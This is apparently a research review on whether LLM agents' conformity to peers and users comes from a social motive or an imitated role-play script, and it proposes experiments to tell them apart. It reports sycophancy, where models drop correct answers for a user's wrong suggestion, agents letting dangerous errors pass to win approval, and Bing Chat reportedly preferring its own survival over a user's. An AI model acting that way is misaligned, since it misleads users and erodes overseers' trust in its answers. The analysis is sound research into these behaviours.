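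Conclusion: the likeness to people is not evidence that a model has a motive.

The argument for a script is that similar behaviour can have different causes, which leaves open whether models have a social motive. Suppose a model with a motive would react to an audience 90 percent of the time, and a model with only a script 80 percent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing a reaction, raise the probability of a motive from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. Bito and colleagues note that their results for performance reviews and future contact match those of experiments with people, but imitation would produce the same match.

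The argument for an imitated script also has a weakness, because predicting what an approval-seeking character will do in a new situation may require a model to work out what would win approval there. If the same computation also guides the model's own actions, imitating a desire for approval may not differ much from having one.

### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a general account of dialogue agents that supports the script explanation. The prompt sets a scene, and the model continues it as someone who fits the description would, drawing on the many characters and plots in its training text. They discuss Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that reportedly told a user it would probably choose its own survival over his. Many characters in the training text say such things when threatened, and on this view the chatbot was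 playing one of them. Similarly, an agent whose prompt places it in a meeting may play a colleague who wants to fit in.

Shanahan and colleagues do not think the model settles on one character in advance. They compare it to a player in twenty questions who never chooses an object but makes up answers consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object each time, while a player who had chosen an object would keep naming the same one.

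They also suggest ways to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If a model is making something up, its answer should vary widely when the user regenerates it. If it is playing an honest but misinformed character, the answer should stay much the same. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adapt its story to what each listener knows, so asking in different contexts can expose it. Mansuri and colleagues' comparison of private and public answers is similar, but it cannot tell a social motive from an imitated script, because a character who wants approval would also say different things in public and in private.

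Shanahan and colleagues' paper is about base models, and they say it is unclear how further training affects their account. They also concede that once an agent's actions have real effects, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character that does so "starts to look a little moot". For example, an agent that lets a dangerous error pass does the same damage whether it wants its colleagues' approval or is playing a character that wants it.

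### A motive whatever its origin

Functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind, defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects, not by what it is made of or how it arose. A functionalist can reply that a stable disposition to do whatever brings acceptance is a wish for acceptance, even if a model learned it from novels. Children learn much of their social behaviour by imitation, and few people would call their wish to fit in fake.

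On this reply, it doesn't matter where the disposition came from, but it must be stable. If an agent seeks approval in office scenes but not in an auction or a code review, its behaviour may depend on the scene. If it stops seeking approval when the prompt gives it a different name and occupation, the wish seems to belong to the character it was playing. An agent that wants acceptance should also adapt to its group, finding reasons to dissent when the group admires dissent.

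A test for a social motive should not require more consistency from models than from people. Someone may defer to colleagues but argue with relatives, and still want approval from both. A shy person can also play a rude one on stage. Differences in an agent's behaviour across settings therefore don't count against a motive, as long as they depend on what the agent stands to gain or lose socially.

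### Whether the Assistant is just another character

A disposition can belong to the model, rather than to a passing character, only if something lasting in the model has that disposition. After post-training, the obvious candidate is the Assistant, the helpful character that answers by default. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, present evidence that post-training gives the Assistant a special position, whereas the role-play view treats it as one character among many.

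They measured a model's uncertainty about its next token by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and rises as more continuations become plausible. When the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B continued its own chat replies, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, about the same as when one continuation has a probability of 99.7 percent and another has the rest. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, close to the entropy of six equally likely continuations.

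Web text may be harder to predict than chat, so the researchers also had five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference. The effect was also essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with model size.

When Asvin G. and Lindsey told the models to speak as pirates or scientists, each model was still more certain on its own text than on text other models had written in the same persona. But Llama was most certain when it had both written and read the text as the default Assistant. Post-training therefore seems to favour one character while leaving the model able to recognise its own text in other personas.

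Another of their experiments is relevant to the game of twenty questions. They gave Llama prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and generated 50 answers to each. The base model chose many different topics, whereas the post-trained model repeatedly chose the same few. The post-trained model also seemed to choose a topic before it wrote its first word. When the researchers began its answer with a different topic, it could often report that it had not written the opening. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the prompt with what it stores when reading a prompt for that other topic. The probability that it would report not having written the opening fell below 1 percent in four of five subject areas and to 16 percent in the fifth.

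Choosing a topic for the next reply is easier than remembering a secret object throughout a game, but it still shows more commitment than one would expect from the twenty-questions comparison. These results support the functionalist's assumption that a post-trained model can have a default character with lasting dispositions. They do not show that this character wants acceptance, because the experiments involve no peers or approval. Asvin G. and Lindsey also suggest that part of the effect comes from how familiar the Assistant's text is after so much training.

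Many conformity experiments may be poor tests of whether post-training gave the Assistant a social motive. Their prompts give the model a new name, invented colleagues and sometimes an occupation, so they may measure the dispositions of a character the model is playing rather than those of the Assistant. A fairer test would be to ask an ordinary assistant, with no role to play, to review other agents' work.

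### Agreement as a product of training

Post-training may also produce agreement without any imitation of how people behave in groups. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human preference judgments favour answers that agree with the user, according to the survey of earlier work in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

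A small preference among raters for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree with users. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the main model learns to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. At the theoretical optimum, this training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for straying. A model that originally agreed 10 percent of the time would then agree 14 percent of the time with *β* = 1 and about 86 percent of the time with *β* = 0.1.

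The calculation describes how often the model agrees but doesn't explain why. This kind of training could produce a wish to please, or just a habit of writing agreeable sentences.

Not all agreement with users comes from such training. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven post-trained models on questions about medicine, economics and business. They first asked each question 50 or 100 times to see how much the model's answer varied. In a separate conversation, the model answered and the user then suggested another, randomly chosen wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to it, in percent, averaged over the seven:

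| Questions | Model had always given the same answer | Model's answers had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Guo and colleagues call switching from a consistent answer pure sycophancy and attribute it to post-training. The study included no base models, so it cannot confirm that post-training is the cause. A model can also give the same wrong answer 100 times, and deferring to the user may then be sensible, especially if the user seems knowledgeable. The researchers did not separate right first answers from wrong ones. Both kinds of switching became more common when the user appeared more expert or the suggestion was more plausible, as they would in an agent that weighs evidence.

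### Whether deference to users extends to peers

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* suggests that when developers reward cooperative behaviour, including deference to information in the prompt, models may also learn to defer to answers attributed to other people or models. It distinguishes this from agreeing with a user. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly treats sycophantic conformity as only one of three ways that communication between agents can worsen their reasoning.

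Experiments on peer pressure often don't separate deference to peers from deference to the user. Soffer and colleagues, for example, put the list of peers' answers in the user's message. A model that has learned to accept what users tell it may therefore follow the list simply because it came from the user. Researchers could separate the two by presenting the same claim in the user's own words, in a peer's message and in a tool's output.

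*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy between debating agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agents' assigned goals. This definition also leaves open whether the agents have a social motive, because their answers alone do not show that they cared about harmony. An agent that abandons a right answer may have been trying to reach the goal and found its peers' argument convincing.

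Comparisons between models suggest that deference to users does not simply carry over to peers. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues found that agreement with users increased with model size. In several experiments with scripted peers, however, larger models yielded less. These studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

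Zhu and colleagues found that post-training lowered conformity to peers in all four pairs of models they tested, and Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models usually yielded at least as often as post-trained ones. Post-training could still have made models somewhat more deferential if a larger gain in attention to the question hid the effect.

### Five tests

At least five tests should give different results depending on whether an agent has a social motive or is imitating a script. Researchers have run parts of three of them, mostly for other purposes.

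| Test | Expected from a motive | Expected from a script | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar scenario | The effect survives if the agent can still gain or lose acceptance | The effect shrinks as the scene becomes less familiar | Partial |
| Different tasks | Models that react most to an audience in one task also do so in others | Reactions depend on the scene | No direct test found |
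| A price for acceptance | The agent gives something up for acceptance alone | The agent pays only in scenes where people typically would | No direct test found |
| A one-sentence persona | The effect survives personas unrelated to agreement | The effect changes with the character | Only for personas that describe agreeing or disagreeing |
| Base and post-trained versions | A motive from post-training is absent in the base model | The effect is already present in the base model | For yielding in general, not for the effect of an audience |

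PsyAgentBench comes closest to testing an unfamiliar scenario, by replacing lines with glyphs. But the models hardly conformed on either task unless the prompt named the conformity experiment, so there was little spontaneous conformity to compare between the tasks. Lee's agents favoured groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon, so agents can show favouritism without recognising the groups' names, though the prompt still presented them as groups.

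Disguising a social situation is difficult because the agent must still be able to learn what wins acceptance. If the disguise hides this completely, even an agent with a social motive has no reason to react. An effect that persisted under the disguise would therefore be stronger evidence for a social motive than its disappearance would be against one. The disguised version must also avoid rewarding the agent for yielding, since small networks playing Chicken learned to defer from points alone.

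The existing results suggest that models don't respond to social pressure consistently across tasks, but they are hard to compare because the experiments differed in many other ways. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but strongly to a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to publicity, evaluation, future contact or better-informed peers in the fruit vote, but it did follow an endorsed speaker more often than a newcomer, and it often followed wrong peers elsewhere.

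A direct test would measure how much more each model yields when its peers can see its answer, and test whether this difference correlates across tasks. Overall yielding rates would be misleading, because a weak model may yield often on every task because its confidence in its answers is low. The test would also need many models. With only six, as in the experiment of Bito and colleagues, the correlation between two tasks would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

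The disagreeable persona in PsyAgentBench eliminated conformity, but the models may simply have followed it as an instruction. Personas that don't mention agreement, such as the pirate and the scientist that Asvin G. and Lindsey used, would be more informative. If a named ballot makes the Assistant yield more but has no effect on the pirate, that tendency probably comes from the Assistant's character or the office scene. If the ballot affects both about equally, the tendency more likely comes from the model.

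The comparisons of base and post-trained models measured only how often each yields to peers. They did not test whether an audience makes a difference, as it should if the models have a social motive. Researchers could test this on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared its base model with versions trained successively on example conversations, preferred answers, and tasks with checkable answers. If rewarding preferred answers creates a wish to please, the effect of an audience should grow most during that stage. If the base model already shows the effect, post-training cannot be its only source.

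### Putting a price on acceptance

Among existing experiments, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* comes closest to giving agents something to lose by conforming. Groups of three agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or a mixture, debated questions from three tests. One set of prompts promised a fixed payoff for each correct answer and told the agents to maximise their total. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield took the idea from research in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias. They expected the payoff to counter any preference for agreement.

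Promising the agents a payoff did not significantly reduce the number of right answers they gave up, and in many cases the number rose. Payment had reduced people's errors in Franzen and Mader's version of Asch's task, but the agents' result has several possible explanations. An agent that took its peers' answers as evidence would keep doing so when it tried harder to be correct. The payoff also existed only in the prompt, and the agents could not tell whether agreeing would cost them anything.

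In a better experiment, the agent would know exactly how many points it loses by agreeing with its peers. In each round, it would choose between two invented codes. Researchers would tell it in the prompt that one earns 10 points and that the other, which four peers have chosen, earns 10 − *k*. The peers' choice would therefore give it no new information about which code earns more. In half the rounds, the peers would see the agent's choice, then welcome the agent if it agreed and respond coolly if it didn't, but their response would never affect its points or later rounds.

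The researchers would vary *k* and estimate how the agent's choices depend on the price and on being seen:

ln(odds of agreeing) = *c* + *av* − *bk*

Here *v* is 1 when the peers can see the choice and 0 when they cannot. The number *a* is the effect of being seen, *b* is the effect of each point lost, and *c* covers everything else, including any tendency to copy. The ratio *a*/*b* is the number of points the agent will give up to be seen agreeing. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the ratio is 4, so the agent agrees as often in public at a loss of 4 points as it does in private at no loss.

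This test works only if the agent cares about the points. Researchers could check whether it picks the code that earns more points when it has no peers, but an agent that does so might still be treating the points as part of a game. A stronger version would take away steps that the agent needs to finish a real task.

If the agent has a social motive, it should give up about as much to be welcomed when the prompt replaces its colleagues with unfamiliar programs that signal welcome in some invented way, as long as it can learn what the signal means. The agent's name and occupation should make little difference. In a group that welcomes dissent, it should be willing to give something up to disagree.

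If the agent is following a script, it should give up much more in an office scene than among the unfamiliar programs, and the amount should change with its persona. It may also keep agreeing with a group that welcomes dissent. If the agent agrees because it is copying its peers, it should agree equally often whether or not they can see it, so *a* should be close to zero in every version.

If the agent gave up about as much for acceptance in every setting and changed sides when the group welcomed dissent, a defender of the role-play view could still say the model was playing one very consistent character. A functionalist would say this character's wish for acceptance was the model's own. They would expect the same behavior from the agent but disagree about what to call the disposition.
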